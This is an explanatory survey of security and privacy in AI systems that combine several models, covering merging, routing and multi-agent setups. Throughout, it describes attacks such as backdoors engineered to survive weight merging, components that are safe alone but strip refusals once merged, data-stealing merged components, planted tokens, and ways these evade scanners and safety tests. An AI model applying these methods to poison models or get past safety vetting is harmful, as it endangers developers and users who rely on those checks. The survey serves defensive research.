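# Security and privacy of AI systems that combine several models

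## Ways of combining models, and where an attacker can stand

A combined AI system is one whose behaviour depends on two or more models, called its components, that are trained or run separately. Developers build them because no single model is best or cheapest at everything. A small model on a phone answers quickly and keeps data on the device, while a large one in a data centre reasons better. Developers therefore average models together, pass queries from one to another, or have several models share a task.

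These arrangements give an attacker openings that a single model does not, such as a component from an unknown source or the traffic between two machines. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models*, note that every added model and link can widen the attack surface (the points where an attacker can get in), and that a weak component can compromise a strong one. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), a paper on attacks against chains of models, argues that analysing the components in isolation is not enough to understand the security of such a system.

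### Three ways of combining

Models can be combined through their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In model merging, a hobbyist might download two free models, one good at mathematics and one good at Japanese, and average their weights into a single model that does both. *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the models need the same architecture and compatible weights, so in practice they should descend from the same base model by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). A Llama model and a Qwen model will not merge. Adapters are a lighter variant, small files of extra weights that adjust a base model without replacing it. Federated learning does the averaging during training. Participants train on their own data and send weight updates, not the data, to a server that averages them. After averaging, the components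 are no longer separate, so nobody can switch one of them off.

Models can also stay separate and share the work of producing one answer. Phone assistants do this. Apple, in Chen and colleagues' example, put a language model of about 3 billion parameters on its devices in 2024 and passes complex requests to models in the cloud. The program that decides which model answers is a router. Some routers choose once per query, and others, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models*, describe, choose token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and call the large model only for the tokens that matter most. Three further techniques belong here:

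- A mixture of experts does the switching inside one model, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks.
- Split inference cuts a model into pieces that run on different machines and pass along activations, the intermediate numbers of the computation.
- Voting puts the same question to several models and takes the majority answer. A close relative averages the scores that the models give to each possible next token.

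In the remaining arrangement, the components send each other messages. An agent is a language model that can call tools and act over several steps. Someone booking a holiday may deal with an orchestrator, an agent that hands the flight search to one agent and the payment to another, then collects the results. Their messages include text and files, and often permission to act. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), define a multi-agent system by interaction rather than the number of models, so three agents that run on the same underlying model still qualify if the output of one can affect another.

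The damage one malicious component can do depends heavily on how the models are combined. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, took five fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, added a sixth that they had made malicious, and measured eight combining methods on ten datasets. They produced the malicious model in four ways: by instruction, by pushing its internal activations in a harmful direction, by fine-tuning on wrong answers, and by reinforcement learning with the rewards inverted. Average performance fell by as much as 35% under one router and 22% under another, but by at most 5% and 7% under two methods based on exchanged text. Averaging next-token scores caused no average loss, because each model contributes only a small share of the total, whereas a router that picks the malicious model lets it supply the whole answer.

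The comparison is slightly uneven, since the experimenters could test score averaging and merging only against the two trained kinds of malicious model, and not against activation steering, which did the most harm elsewhere. But the routers also lost more than the merges against the trained kinds, so the ordering probably holds. One merging method was unharmed because it keeps a new model only if the merged result scores better, and these malicious models gave visibly bad answers. A malicious model that behaves well on the test questions would pass that filter, which is a larger reason for caution about merging.

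### Four positions for an attacker

| Position | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who only sends input | The system's outputs and perhaps which model families it uses, but not its weights, hidden instructions or internal traffic | Prompts, and outside material such as web pages or e-mails that the system may read |
| A supplier of one component | Everything about that component, usually little about the others | The component's weights, training data or accompanying code, before delivery |
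| A participant who sees what components exchange | The messages, weight updates, activations or caches that reach this participant | Nothing, if the participant only watches; otherwise whatever it sends on |
| A user who combines models that others supplied | Each component's outputs, and for openly published models the weights too | Which components to use, in what order, and for which part of a task |

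An outsider can attack a system without interacting with it directly, by planting text in a document and waiting for an application to retrieve it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists this kind of attacker separately.

A supplier's influence normally ends at delivery, so the harm must already be inside the component and must survive whatever the buyer does to it. Participants vary more, from a machine that follows the protocol but keeps a copy of what it sees to a Byzantine participant, who may send anything, including values chosen to do the most harm. Whoever runs the router, the averaging server or the shared memory is also a participant, and sees more than the others. *SoK* puts this infrastructure attacker in a separate category.

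When the attacker is the user who combines the models, every component may be benign and work as designed, and the victim is a third party or one of the suppliers. *SoK* lists four attackers, and *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines six for models offered as cloud services, but neither gives this position a separate entry. Both lists start from a system that somebody else has assembled. One person can hold several positions, as when a customer who fine-tunes a model also controls the documents it retrieves.

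### Terms for attacks and for privacy

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word, a phrasing or a topic. Without the trigger, the model performs normally and can pass standard benchmarks, so backdoors are well suited to a malicious supplier.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although it came from an unauthorised source. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens, with no hard boundary between them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it. An e-mail that makes an assistant forward its owner's files is a prompt injection, even though the assistant may not have broken any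 content rule.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. It is hard to compare across papers because they define it differently. In *SoK*, Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found 13 that compute such a rate, with different units and conditions for success. A 60% rate per message, for example, is not comparable to a 60% rate per complete run. The rate also doesn't measure severity, since a success may be an offensive paragraph or an unauthorised payment. It also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence broke all twelve, with rates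 above 90% against most of them.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what anyone else sees. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and a randomised procedure M, such as training with added noise. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose δ is negligible and some outcome has a probability of 1% without a given record. With ε = 1, adding the record can raise that probability to at most about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the permitted factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee places no limit on how likely this outcome can become. In training, developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise.

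The guarantee covers only the procedure M. Even if a developer trains a model with differential privacy, filtering its outputs or removing duplicates from the training data can reveal whose records were in the set. Zhou and colleagues use this case to show that a proof about one layer of a service may not hold for the whole service.

### A test for attacks that belong to the combination

Many attacks on combined systems are ordinary attacks that don't depend on there being several models. To identify those that do, we can ask whether the attack would disappear if one model of equal ability did the whole job. The single model must be equally able because several models together may be more dangerous simply by being more capable, which is a different concern.

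An ordinary jailbreak fails the test because the problem remains when one equally able model replaces the set of routed models. A router might send the prompt to the model in the pool that is easiest to jailbreak, but then only the resulting increase in the attack's success rate is due to the combination.

A poisoned merge is an attack that depends on combining models. A supplier publishes a model with a hidden flaw, and someone else averages its weights into their own model. If one developer had trained a single model for the whole job, the flaw could not have entered this way. A saboteur could still tamper with that developer's training data, but would need different access and face different checks.

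A mixture of experts is a borderline case of combining models. One developer normally trains all the experts together, so no outside party supplies any of them, and poisoned training data is the same threat as for any other model. However, the model routes each token to particular experts, and an attack that manipulates this routing would have no target in a model that uses all its weights for every token. *Large Model Based Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents distributing the experts across devices, and splitting a model into segments, as ways for devices to share a model too large for any one of them. The owners of those devices then become participants, which makes the case for treating the threats as specific to combined models much stronger.

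*SoK* refines the test with four labels. An effect is inherited if it stays much the same when the interaction is removed, amplified if interaction makes it more likely or more harmful, and composition-induced if it appears only when parts are combined. The fourth label, structurally multi-agent, is for properties that exist only among several members. A single model cannot collude, for example, so comparing it with a colluding group is uninformative. The experimenter has to keep the group and change one relation in it, for instance by cutting a channel.

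Few experimenters make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of effects that could be inherited or amplified, and only 6 included a run with a single agent. Of 36 works on effects without a meaningful single-agent counterpart, 12 varied the relation in question. The other evaluations can show that an attack succeeds against a multi-agent system, but not whether the interaction contributed to its success.

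### How surveys divide the field, and what they call open

Surveys of construction methods mostly sort them by technique or purpose. Lu and colleagues divide them into merging, ensembles (which combine outputs) and cooperation, and observe that each places looser demands on the models than the one before. Wang and colleagues sort by whether the builder wants performance, lower cost, privacy between device and cloud, or trustworthiness. Security surveys are instead organized around the attack or the system. *SoK* traces each attack from the attacker's starting position, through the interactions it crosses, to the resulting failure. Zhou and colleagues divide a model service into five layers, from the supply of models to the use of their outputs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cover eight stages, from data collection to maintenance.

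The security surveys map the field differently but share one complaint, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put as "Current defenses rarely compose." They describe a malicious document that first influences retrieval, then biases a summary, then triggers a tool call and finally hides the evidence in a report. Such an attack may get through even if the filter at each stage does well in its own tests. There is little evidence on this, because hardly anyone tests protections together. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 7 span more than one layer, and none evaluates how mechanisms at different layers combine. One of their untested cases is a server whose hardware hides customers' data from its operator but which reuses cached prompts across customers, so one customer might learn from response times what another has asked.

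Privacy methods often lack formal guarantees. In a common design, a small model on the user's device removes names and other identifiers before a prompt goes to the cloud. Zhou and colleagues point out that this protects explicit identifiers better than the meaning of the request, and a medical question can identify a patient without naming anyone. Some systems enforce a differential-privacy budget on what leaves the device, but both Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues list formal guarantees for systems that span device and cloud as an unsolved problem.

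## Poisoned components in merged models

A poisoned component is a model whose harmful behavior carries over into any model made by merging it with others. An example is a useful medical model containing a backdoor, which a stranger merges with a mathematics model and a translation model.

Most merging methods build on one formula:

merged weights = base weights + c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂ + … + cₙΔₙ

Here Δᵢ is the task vector of model i, the difference between its weights and those of the base model. The coefficient cᵢ sets how much of that difference goes into the result. Researchers call this task arithmetic because adding a task vector gives the base model a skill and subtracting it removes the skill. The victim does the merging and chooses the coefficients, which the attacker does not know. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the standard value in task arithmetic, however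 many models are merged, while plain averaging gives each of n models a coefficient of 1/n. More elaborate methods such as TIES first discard small or conflicting weight changes, but they also scale down the rest.

### Why ordinary backdoors fade

Suppose a model scores the possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. On some input, the correct answer leads the attacker's answer by 2 points, and the trigger adds 4 points to the attacker's answer, so the backdoored model gives the wrong answer when used alone. If the victim merges it with a coefficient of 0.3 and the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion, the trigger adds only 1.2 points and the attack fails. To succeed at 0.3, the trigger would have to add more than 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7 points, before merging. In an average of ten models, it would have to add more than 20 points.

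Real networks are not linear, but Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in image classifiers. They merged six models, one of them backdoored. On a task with 100 kinds of object, BadNets, an attack that teaches a model to react to a fixed image patch, succeeded 100% of the time before merging and 5% afterwards. The best of the older attacks reached 28% after merging. As the researchers lowered the coefficient in steps from 1 to 0, the model's internal representation of a triggered picture moved away from the attacker's class and back towards its true class.

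The clean models cancel little of the backdoor because task vectors for different tasks point in almost unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.042 in these experiments, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The backdoor fades mainly because the coefficient scales it down, so the attacker's main difficulty is making the backdoor work without knowing the coefficient.

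### Attacks built to survive merging

BadMerging, the first attack designed for this setting, is meant to work at any merging coefficient from 0 to 1. At 0, the merged model contains nothing from the attacker, so the attacker searches for a small image patch that already shifts the public base model's predictions towards the chosen class. At 1, the attacker's model dominates, so the attacker also trains that model to respond to the same patch. Further training on blends of the two models' internal representations covers the values in between. Under task arithmetic, the patch search and the training each succeeded about 20% of the time alone, and 98% of the time together.

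The attack also works on tasks that another supplier contributed. The supplier of a general object classifier could make the merged model classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, even though someone else supplied the traffic-sign model. The attacker needs only the name of the target class and a few pictures of it. Such attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time in the main experiments, though the rate was 87% for one target class in a later test.

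Language models are harder to attack in this way than classifiers. A classifier makes one choice from a fixed list, while a language model writes token by token, and each token depends on the ones before. If merging leaves a model with an 80% chance of getting each token of the attacker's target right, it produces a full ten-token target only about 11% of the time.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, strengthened the backdoor to compensate for the scaling. They fine-tuned a base model twice on the same data, once with a backdoor and once without, and took the difference in weights. They kept mostly the large changes, amplified them and added them to the base model. They then trained the result on an ordinary task so that the model would perform its advertised task. In the toy case, doubling the trigger's effect would raise its contribution after merging from 1.2 points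 to 2.4, just enough for the backdoor to work.

Amplifying a backdoor can damage the model that carries it. LoBAM, an earlier attack that also amplifies the backdoor, reached 100% success at its stronger setting in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but the model that the attacker would upload scored 0% on its advertised task, so buyers would have no reason to merge it. Merge Hijacking avoided this problem largely through the thinning step. Without that step, its success rate fell to about 34%. On merges of three Llama-3-8B models, it succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts under four merging algorithms, and the merged model lost at most 3.4 points of accuracy on clean inputs.

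### Training against simulated merges

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, a team that includes three of the BadMerging researchers, went further and put the merge itself into the attacker's training. The attacker controls one component and knows the base model. The victim's merging algorithm, the coefficients and the other components are all unknown. During training, the attacker repeatedly simulates a merge and adjusts the task vector until the attack works in it. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the Δ that solves

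min over Δ of the average over c of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of L(base + cΔ + ε) ]

L measures how far the merged model is from doing what the attacker wants. The procedure draws the coefficient c at random from a plausible range. ε stands for the influence of the other components, which the attacker cannot see, and δ limits its size. For each c, the procedure finds the ε that would damage the attack most, then changes Δ so that the attack still works. Random values of ε worked poorly, because in a space with billions of dimensions a random direction is almost never one that affects the attack much. A second addition makes the attack less sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so it also works on prompts the attacker never trained on.

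The researchers applied this to four threats: backdoors, prompt injection, jailbreaking, and extraction of the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model). The attack makes the merged model vulnerable to known kinds of malicious prompts. They tested six merging algorithms and more than 170 merged models, mostly built from Llama-3-8B. The table gives average success rates for four of the algorithms, first on prompts like those in the attacker's training and then on different ones.

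| Threat | Clean merge | Best earlier method | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% / 0% | 22.5% / 51.9% | 100% / 99.3% |
| Prompt injection | 29.5% / 34.6% | 43.3% / 44.4% | 48.3% / 47.3% |
| Jailbreaking | 2% / 27% | 18.5% / 53.5% | 77.3% / 68.3% |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8% / 8% | 39.8% / 39.4% | 78% / 78.9% |

The backdoor result is the strongest. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time when the other components descended from a further-trained version of the base model. For prompt injection, the gain over earlier methods is small. Zhang and colleagues explain that an injected instruction counts as successful only if the model also completes the injected task, which Llama-3-8B often can't do. Success reached 57% with the stronger Qwen-2.5-7B. For jailbreaks, the gain is nearly 59 points on familiar prompts and 15 on unfamiliar ones.

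The malicious component also improved the merged model. Under task arithmetic, the clean merge reached 123% of the base model's performance, and the poisoned merges reached between 128% and 133%. The attacker had trained the component to keep its ordinary skills despite interference from other models, which honest suppliers don't normally do. In *Among Us*, a filter stopped the crude malicious models by accepting a new component only if it raised the merged model's test score. A filter of this kind would probably accept the component described here.

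Yuan and colleagues report a backdoor success rate of 92% or more for Merge Hijacking, but in Zhang and colleagues' RogueMerge experiments the rate was 0% under all four algorithms. Yuan and colleagues mostly merged models trained on short classification tasks and used a single word as the target output, while Zhang and colleagues merged models trained for open-ended work and required an exact web address. These differences may explain much of the gap, but not all of it, since Yuan and colleagues also report success on mathematics and code. Researchers may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. Merge Hijacking seems to work in some settings and be fragile in others.

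### A component that steals from its partners

A poisoned component can also expose the training data of the models merged with it. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a victim who has fine-tuned a model on private text, such as company e-mails, and merges it with a downloaded mathematics model so that it can do mathematics as well. The attacker has trained the downloaded model to respond to a special instruction by filling in personal details blanked out of passages from its training data. In a second version of the attack, the model states whether a given passage was in its training data. The merged model does the same with the victim's data, and the attacker can question it through an ordinary chat page.

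The instruction recovered 3.3% of the blanked details in e-mails from the company Enron from a Llama model before merging and 27.4% afterwards. For a Gemma model, recovery rose from 1.8% to 32%. These comparisons overstate the attack's effect, because nobody had trained the unmerged models to follow the instruction. A simpler known attack, which gives the model the text before the missing detail and lets it continue, recovered 17.4% and 20.3% from the same unmerged models. Compared with the best attack on each unmerged model, the phishing model increased recovery by 9 to 12 percentage points on the Enron e-mails, about 2 to 4 on European court cases, and less than 2 on a third dataset.

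The attacker also needs the text around the missing detail and some similar private data to train the phishing model. Locations and genders were the easiest details to recover, and a guess at someone's gender is often right anyway. In the test for whether a passage was in the training data, the phishing instruction usually did no better than chance before the merge. Afterwards it scored between 56% and 80%, where 50% is chance. Known attacks that read the model's internal probabilities scored 73% to 78% without any merge, so the phishing model mainly makes such an attack possible for someone who sees only text.

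With the disguised phishing model, the merged Llama model still leaked 15.4% of details on average, almost as many as with the undisguised version. It scored 44.8% on mathematics questions, compared with 50.3% when a genuine mathematics model was used instead.

### A harmful token from another model's vocabulary

Models from different families have different vocabularies, which is one obstacle to combining them. Each token in a vocabulary has its own row of numbers in the model's weights. Tokenizer transplantation copies tokens from a donor model into a base model by computing a suitable row for each new token. The usual method writes the token's row in the donor as a weighted sum of the rows of tokens that both models share. It then takes the same weighted sum of the base model's rows for those tokens.

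*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose two shared tokens have rows of 5 and 5 in the donor, but 5 and 3 in the base. A new token with weights of +1 and −1 comes out as 0 in the donor and 2 in the base. Real rows contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same. The attacker picks weights that make the new token nearly inactive in the donor but very likely to be output by the base model. The attacker adds only this token to the donor and leaves its existing parameters unchanged, so the donor passes ordinary tests.

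In 10 of 20 pairings of five small models, the base model wrote the planted token in at least half of its responses to one set of prompts, while the donor wrote it in at most 5%. One Gemma donor could attack 13 different base models, given a separate planted token for each, and on 8 of them the token appeared in more than 99% of responses. The attacker also chooses the token's text, which may be an insult in the middle of a correct answer or a hidden mark that identifies the model. In some pairings, the model repeated the token endlessly and became useless.

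This attack does not depend on the victim's merging coefficients, because the transplantation tool builds the new row directly. Merging the resulting model with a clean one did not remove the token, and fine-tuning suppressed it mainly on prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data. On encyclopaedia text it still appeared in more than 87% of responses. However, the experiments assume that the victim accepts all new tokens automatically, which is the default in MergeKit, a popular merging tool. Someone who tested each new token before deployment might catch the malicious one.

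### Does merging dilute backdoors?

Merging might serve as a defence if it weakens ordinary backdoors. Arora and colleagues proposed this in 2024, calling it a "free lunch", after observing that merging several backdoored models sometimes cancelled their backdoors.

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested whether merging dilutes a backdoor, under conditions that favour dilution. They merged ten image classifiers trained for the same task, one of them backdoored, and gave each a coefficient of 0.1. The success rate of BadNets fell to about 0.2%, but BadMerging still succeeded 27% of the time on one dataset and 84% on another. The researchers then strengthened BadMerging by estimating the backdoor's direction several times, each time subtracting a different clean model from the backdoored one, and keeping only the weight changes that had the same sign in every estimate.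 This raised the success rates to 97% and almost 100%.

Dilution works against a backdoor built for a single model, especially if the victim averages many models, but it fails if the attacker expected a merge. The victim usually cannot tell whether the attacker did. The victim can give a component a smaller coefficient, but this weakens its useful skills along with the backdoor.

The limits of dilution are less clear for language models. Zhang and colleagues varied the RogueMerge component's coefficient only between 0.25 and 0.4, arguing that people rarely use values as low as 0.1. RogueMerge's jailbreak success fell from 88% to 64% as the number of merged tasks rose to five, so averaging ten models might weaken it considerably more. Merge Hijacking failed when the poisoned model's share of the merge was very small, but a share of 0.2 was enough for a high success rate.

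Relying on several backdoors to cancel each other out would be unwise. When Yuan and colleagues merged two malicious models with different triggers, both backdoors worked. Pawlak and colleagues found that BadMerging backdoors resemble one another, and that adding a second one often strengthened the first. A likely reason is that these attacks all exploit weaknesses already in the shared base model.

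### Subtracting or counteracting a backdoor

This resemblance suggests a defence. Pawlak and colleagues treat a backdoor as a separate vector, the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one trained on the same task. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's backdoor can make a simple one, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtract its vector from the merged model. If backdoors share some structure, this also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

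The defence helps, but not by much. In the ten-model merge, the better of its two versions reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 17% on one dataset and from 84% to 65% on the other, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Against the strengthened attack, it reduced the success rate only from 97% to 89% on the first dataset and hardly at all on the second.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that subtraction has a basic difficulty, because the weights that carry a backdoor also carry useful skills. Their alternative is to train a separate anti-backdoor model and blend it in:

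new weights = base weights + (1 − α)Δ_merged + αΔ_anti

The anti-backdoor model learns to answer correctly even when its internal representation is disturbed as a trigger would disturb it. A larger α, between 0 and 1, suppresses the backdoor more but also scales down the merged model's skills, so the anti-backdoor model has to preserve them. The defender therefore needs some clean data, but doesn't need to know the trigger or which component is malicious. Zhu and colleagues report that the method strongly suppresses backdoors and preserves ordinary performance, both for fully fine-tuned models and for adapters.

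The method relies on the blended model's internal representations being close to a blend of the two models' representations. Zhu and colleagues show that the approximation error is at most α(1 − α)λd²/2, where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and λ limits how sharply the representations curve between them. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible error, so the method has the weakest theoretical support for models that fine-tuning has changed a lot.

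Another defence, CleanGen, compares a model's output with that of a clean reference model as the text is generated, and replaces suspicious tokens. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it stopped Merge Hijacking completely when the attacker's target output was a fixed word, but accuracy on one task dropped from 85% to 57%. When the backdoor reversed the correct label, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time.

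Zhang and colleagues did not test subtraction against RogueMerge, but they tested norm clipping, which caps the size of each task vector. The technique comes from federated learning, where poisoned updates pose a similar problem. A strict cap removed the backdoor but also reduced the merged model's performance from 132% of the base model's to 112%, well below the clean merge. System prompt extraction still worked 66% of the time. Fine-tuning the malicious component on clean data before the merge left the backdoor's success rate at 98%, and comparing task vectors did not reveal which one was malicious.

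Trying known attack prompts on a component before merging it exposes the basic versions of RogueMerge's other three attacks, because these work without a trigger. If an attacker adds a trigger, the component behaves almost exactly like a clean model in such tests, and the attacks remain about as effective when the trigger is present. The buyer then has to find the trigger or the target output. BAIT, a leading backdoor scanner, gave RogueMerge's backdoor a score of 0.38, well below its alarm threshold of 0.85. Even a perfect scanner for individual components would miss backdoors that appear only after merging.

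## Components that are harmless alone and harmful together

The obvious defence against poisoned components is to check every model before merging it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, give this as the natural remedy and then show how an attacker can get around it. The reasoning behind the remedy runs as follows:

1. Each component passes its safety test.
2. Combining the components preserves the property that the test measured.
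3. The test covers the inputs that matter.
4. So the combined system is safe.

Backdoors such as RogueMerge's exploit gaps in the third premise. The component is already harmful, and a tester who happened to try the trigger would see the harm. Other attacks break the second premise. Their components behave safely even if the tester knows the trigger, and cause harm only when someone combines them.

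### How harmless changes add up

Suppose a model has only two weights, and changing them by (1, 0) makes it stop refusing dangerous requests. Suppose also that a large change to the second weight, in either direction, keeps it refusing. An attacker publishes one model changed by (1, 3) and another changed by (1, −3). Each model is safe alone, and each change looks unlike the harmful one because it is mostly to the second weight. When someone averages the two models, the changes to the second weight cancel, leaving a change of (1, 0), and the merged model stops refusing dangerous requests.

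The attack's success depends on how the victim merges the models. If the victim gives one model 90% of the weight, the result is (1, 2.4), and most of the protective change remains. If the victim averages the models equally but applies only 40% of the change, the result is (0.4, 0), which may be too small to matter.

MergeBackdoor, an attack by Wang and colleagues, trains a set of models together so that each is harmless alone but the merged model has a backdoor. After every batch of examples, the attacker simulates the merge. The attacker trains the separate models to answer correctly even when the input contains the trigger, and trains the simulated merged model to give the attacker's answer. On twelve datasets of images and text, the trigger worked on the separate models no more often than random guessing would, but it worked nearly 100% of the time after merging. The attacked models included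 the language models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Backdoor detectors failed to identify the separate models.

The attacker has to supply every model in the trained set, and the victim has to choose at least two models from that attacker. In Wang and colleagues' tests of larger merges, the set also worked alongside clean models, so the attacker doesn't need to control the whole merge.

### TrojanMerge, and how safe its parts are

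Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, apply the cancelling idea directly to the weights. Their attack, TrojanMerge, needs no trigger, because the merged model answers harmful requests from anyone. The attacker first estimates ΔW, the part of a weight matrix that makes the model refuse, by comparing how the model responds to safe and unsafe inputs. The attacker then splits it into two pieces such that

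ΔU₁ + ΔU₂ = 2ΔW

and subtracts one piece from each model. Averaging the two models subtracts exactly ΔW.

The attacker also tries to choose pieces that meet two further conditions. Each piece should leave the direction of the layer's response to harmful requests unchanged, so that each separate model still refuses them, and should disturb the model's ordinary skills as little as possible. The first condition conflicts with the goal of the attack because two models fine-tuned from the same base have similar weights. If neither piece changed the direction of the response, their average would hardly change it either. The attacker therefore has to compromise, which may be why the separate models aren't entirely harmless.

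The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| First source, modified | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second source, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Second source, modified | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
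| Merge of the modified models | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Li and colleagues call the differences between original and modified sources minimal, citing a Mistral model as an example. Their figures support this for only three of the six modified models. The first Llama 2 source went from 3.1% to 26.3%, which anyone who compared it with the original would notice. A buyer who applied a fixed pass mark might miss the change, since unmodified Mistral models already score 22% to 25%.

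The Mistral pair gives the clearest evidence against the second premise. Its sources stayed about as safe as before, yet merging them raised the harmful score to 85.4%. But these two models lost 14 and 16 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than any of the others. The second Llama 3 source was the best disguised. Its harmful score rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%, and it lost about 5 points on the exam. Its partner's harmful score rose from 1.0% to 23.3%, so a buyer who checked both models carefully would probably have rejected one of them.

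The merged scores are also close to a best case for the attacker, because Li and colleagues searched for the most harmful merging settings wherever they did not fix the settings in advance. The settings affect harm as they do in the toy case. With a 60:40 split between the two Mistral models, the harmful score was 84.8%, and with a 90:10 split it fell to 46.9%. When the merge applied only 40% of the combined change, the Llama 3 score was 20%. Harm rose sharply at around 60%, the share a victim would apply by giving each of two models the standard coefficient of 0.3.

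Li and colleagues tried one defence, a method by Hammoud and colleagues that uses safety data to choose how much of each model to include in the merge. It put nearly all the weight on one of the two models. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the user doesn't get a real merge, but the user also avoids the harmful model that a real merge would produce, and such a lopsided result could serve as a warning.

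### When one poisoned model is enough

*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SMOKE, an attack that does not need a second malicious model. The attacker changes one component, which the victim then merges with benign models that the attacker has never seen. The merged model answers harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase.

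Each possible setting of a model's weights is a point in a space with billions of dimensions. In one region of this space, the safe region, the model refuses harmful requests even when the trigger is present. Merging moves the model to another point. SMOKE places the poisoned model just inside the boundary of the safe region, where a merge is likely to move it outside.

Chen and colleagues prove that such models exist if some possible merge crosses the boundary outwards. A model just inside the crossing point is safe until that merge pushes it over. They also prove that such models must lie near the boundary. If merging moves the weights by at most a distance ρ, the models must lie within ρ of the boundary, because a model further away cannot reach it. Not every model that close becomes unsafe, because a merge could push it deeper into the safe region instead.

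The attacker must therefore train the model so that most merges push it outwards. Like RogueMerge, SMOKE simulates a merge at each training step, with interference chosen to weaken the attack. The model learns to comply with triggered requests after the simulated merge but, unlike RogueMerge's component, to refuse them when used alone. When Chen and colleagues used random interference instead, the attack on a Llama model succeeded at most 12.5% of the time.

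They tested SMOKE on 120 harmful requests, with three merging algorithms and one or two honest partners. The table gives the share of requests that the tested model answered harmfully, as judged by a language model.

| Base model | Poisoned model alone, with trigger | Merged, with trigger | Merged, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 76–81% | 10–18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 72–83% | 2–33% |
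| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 82–86% | 0% |

A simpler measure, which checks for stock refusal phrases, gives a success rate of 86% to 96% with the trigger. The judge's figures are lower because the judge also required the answer to contain something harmful.

This is stronger evidence against component vetting than TrojanMerge provides, because the model on its own refused every request, with or without the trigger. Chen and colleagues also tried BEAT, a detector that looks for requests containing a trigger. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 50 to 57 on the poisoned models alone and 94 to 100 after merging. The low scores are unsurprising because a model that refuses requests both with and without the trigger gives the detector little to distinguish them by.

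The attacker advertises the poisoned model as a safety specialist, and it scored 100% on a test of refusing harmful requests. Adding it to a merge of Llama models raised the merged model's safety score from 74% to 83% but lowered its coding score from 78% to 72%. A developer who ran the usual safety test before and after adding the poisoned model would conclude that it had improved safety.

### The same failure without shared weights

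The second premise can also fail when the models stay separate. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a user who passes work between two models that other people supplied. One is capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other is permissive but too weak to do much damage. The user gives the capable model the difficult but innocent parts of the task and the weak model the easy but harmful parts.

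The capable model is considered safe because it refuses harmful tasks, and the weaker model because it can't do them. Neither reason applies when the two are combined. Improving the capable model's refusals would not help as long as the requests it receives look harmless, because it never produces anything harmful itself.

The main experiment tested whether models could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2% to 3% of 300 tasks, Claude 3 Opus on none, and the two together on 43%. When Jones and colleagues split the tasks in the same way but gave both parts to one model, the success rates were about 3% for Llama and 0% for Claude. The gain therefore came from using two different models and not merely from dividing the work.

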